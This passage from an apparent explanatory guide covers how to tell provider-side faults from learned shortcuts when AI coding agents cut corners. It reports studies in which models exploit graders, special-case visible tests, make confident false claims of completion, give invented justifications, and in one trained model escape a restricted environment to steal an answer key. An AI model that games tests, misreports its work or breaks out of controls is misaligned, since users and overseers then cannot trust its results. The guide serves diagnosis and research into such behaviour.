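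An investigator's baseline can miss a learned shortcut if the tasks are too easy. All 13 models Thaman tested used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, although that change alone could be due to chance. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easier tasks, possibly because an agent has to understand a complicated project before it can fool its tests. So the baseline should include tasks as hard as the ones that prompted the complaint.

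### The same model before and after training

The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's weights while keeping the serving setup the same, which only someone who can train the model can do. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a model the size of Claude Opus, using 80 environments they knew were exploitable. They call the result Hacker-Opus.

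Hacker-Opus learned to exploit the environments, and its behaviour also got worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other companies' systems to steal an answer key. The model it started from never made such an attack. In its reasoning, Hacker-Opus expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. In tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, it seemed well behaved.

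Provider-side causes can hardly explain this difference, because the same researchers ran both versions and the behaviour changed with the training. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exploitable environments, which would require a third version given the same amount of training on sound ones. The result shows that training can produce this behaviour, but Hacker-Opus is an experimental model, so it doesn't show that training has done so in any model on sale. For a complaint about an ordinary coding agent, the most useful finding is that the bad behaviour depended on a visible grader. An investigator could give an agent the same task with and without a mention of automated tests and see whether the shortcuts change.

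Other kinds of training can also change the tendency. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without showing examples of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The model then reward hacked more or less often, depending on the texts.

Outside researchers can do similar experiments with open weights. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a practical design with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model gets 500 steps of reinforcement learning, with rewards from a leaky grader that it can fool. A strict grader is used only to audit the results. If the pass rate on the leaky grader rises much more than the rate on the strict one, the model has learned to exploit the leak.

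### Developers' own measurements

Developers can test a known set of weights on servers they control, so their figures avoid some of the problems that outsiders face. They publish many of them in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of exploiting the grader on impossible tasks:

| Task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that discourages it |
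|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Programming | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a graphical interface | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The prompt lowered the programming rate by 17.5 points for Mythos Preview but by only 7.5 for Opus 4.6. On the interface tasks, Opus 4.6 did worse with the prompt, although this could be chance. These figures show the same mixture of causes as the invented example.

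Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that, unless noted otherwise, the company tested the final version of the model with its safeguards on. This holds the weights fixed, but the safeguards are a provider-side layer that can affect the measurements. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, which could lead to false claims that a job is done. The company found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) when it monitored internal use. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to gain improper access to a service. Bypassing such controls is very different from leaving a source file unread, so this low rate is weak evidence about ordinary corner-cutting.

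Developers can also get their figures wrong or miss a problem. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected the results for "Claude Code Impossible Tasks" in its system card for Claude Opus 4, more than three months after publication. Anthropic later admitted, when writing about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment that severe. A system card that reports no problem therefore does not prove that a behavior seen in deployment comes from the provider's software.

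### Asking the model why it stopped

Users often ask an agent why it skipped a step, and it usually gives a fluent answer. But the model generates that answer like any other text, from its weights and the conversation. It normally has no access to the numerical precision, the server that handled the request, or a recent change to a product default. If the harness has deleted its earlier reasoning, it has no access to that either.

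A model can also misread its own logs by mistaking hidden reasoning for missing reasoning, as bcherny warned on Hacker News. When one user in that thread complained about a clumsy design, the model replied with a detailed admission that the work was "ad-hoc". The reply described the fault in the code but wasn't evidence of its cause. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 often says that it can't introspect reliably.

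Reasoning written during the task is better evidence than an explanation afterwards, because it can show how the model arrived at the shortcut. Among the models with visible reasoning that Thaman tested, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification. R1-Zero cited "time constraints" to justify its empty file, though the system prompt mentioned no time limit. The harness did enforce a 15-minute limit. The other 28% of exploits came with no justification, so the absence of one doesn't rule out a learned shortcut.

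An investigator can test whether a model's explanations for a failure are reliable by causing the failure on purpose. For example, the investigator could delete an instruction from some sessions, leave it in others, and ask the model each time why it didn't follow the instruction. If the model apologises for carelessness just as often when the instruction was missing as when it was present, its explanations are useless for diagnosing the cause.

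### Blaming the provider for a real trait

It is just as easy to blame the provider for a learned shortcut, particularly after the provider has admitted a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bug affects 1% of requests and makes the agent take shortcuts in half of them, while the weights produce shortcuts in 9% of the rest. Of every 1,000 requests, the bug affects 10 and causes shortcuts in 5, and the weights cause shortcuts in about 89 of the other 990. A user who blames the bug for a shortcut seen while it is active will be wrong about 95% of the time.

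Some of the people who complained about Claude Code in April 2026 suspected the model itself. In the thread with bcherny, the user koverstreet reported that Claude rushed to finish even at high effort. Compared with a much smaller Qwen model, koverstreet said, Opus wrote better code but ignored problems it seemed to understand perfectly well. This was one person's impression, and the bug that discarded reasoning was active at the time. But if koverstreet was right, fixing the bug and restoring the default effort would not have stopped this behavior.

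A successful fix by the provider doesn't prove that the provider caused the problem. A strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small problems, and a larger context window stopped Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, but neither the loose prompt nor the smaller window had created these tendencies. If everyone treats such a workaround as proof of the cause, the developer has less reason to correct the training.

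The clean baseline also guards against this mistake, because the investigator can run it during the incident and again after the fix. If the agent takes shortcuts in 9% of runs both times, the incident doesn't explain them.

### Matching symptoms to causes

The checks in this table are ordered roughly by how much work they take. Where the last column mentions an unchanged rate, the investigator needs enough runs to detect an effect as large as the one users complain about.

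| Symptom | Likely cause | Cheapest check | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file or reply breaks off | Output cap | Read the stop reason | Every reply ended naturally, including helpers' replies |
| Style or quality changes suddenly, or a helper misses files | Another model answered | Read the `model` field in the logs | The rate is the same with a pinned version from the original provider |
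| Fewer reads and tests since a product update | Lower effort | Set effort to high and confirm it in the request | The rate is unchanged at high effort |
| The agent forgets its reasons after a break | Lost reasoning | Repeat the task in a fresh session | It is equally forgetful in a fresh session |
| The agent breaks early instructions late in a long session | Compaction | Restore the instruction in a copy of the session | It breaks the instruction just as often |
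| Short final reports leave out failures | Instruction to be brief | Use a minimal prompt | The reports leave out failures just as often |
| Stray characters, loops or malformed tool calls | Serving fault or poor quantization | Repeat in new sessions on another host | The rate is the same on several hosts, or on local weights at full precision |
| Code passes visible tests by special-casing them, or the agent invents results | Learned shortcut | Add hidden tests and use the clean baseline | The shortcuts disappear at the baseline, on tasks just as hard and with the same tests visible |

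Some symptoms, such as a confident report despite unread files, fit several rows of the table. In that case it is best to start at the top, because reading two fields in a log takes almost no effort.

### What to report

A claim that a model cuts corners is hard to check if readers don't know how it was running. Researchers should publish the following for every condition:

- the exact model version they requested and the name in each response
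- the host, or for local weights the precision and the serving software
- the dates and hours of the runs
- the full system prompt, the task instructions, and the harness version with its tools
- the effort level as sent, any separate limit on reasoning, and the sampling settings
- the output cap, the context window and the number of compactions
- the count of each stop reason, with refusals, fallbacks, timeouts and repeated calls listed separately
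- the number of tasks and runs, the definition of a shortcut, and the raw logs where privacy allows.
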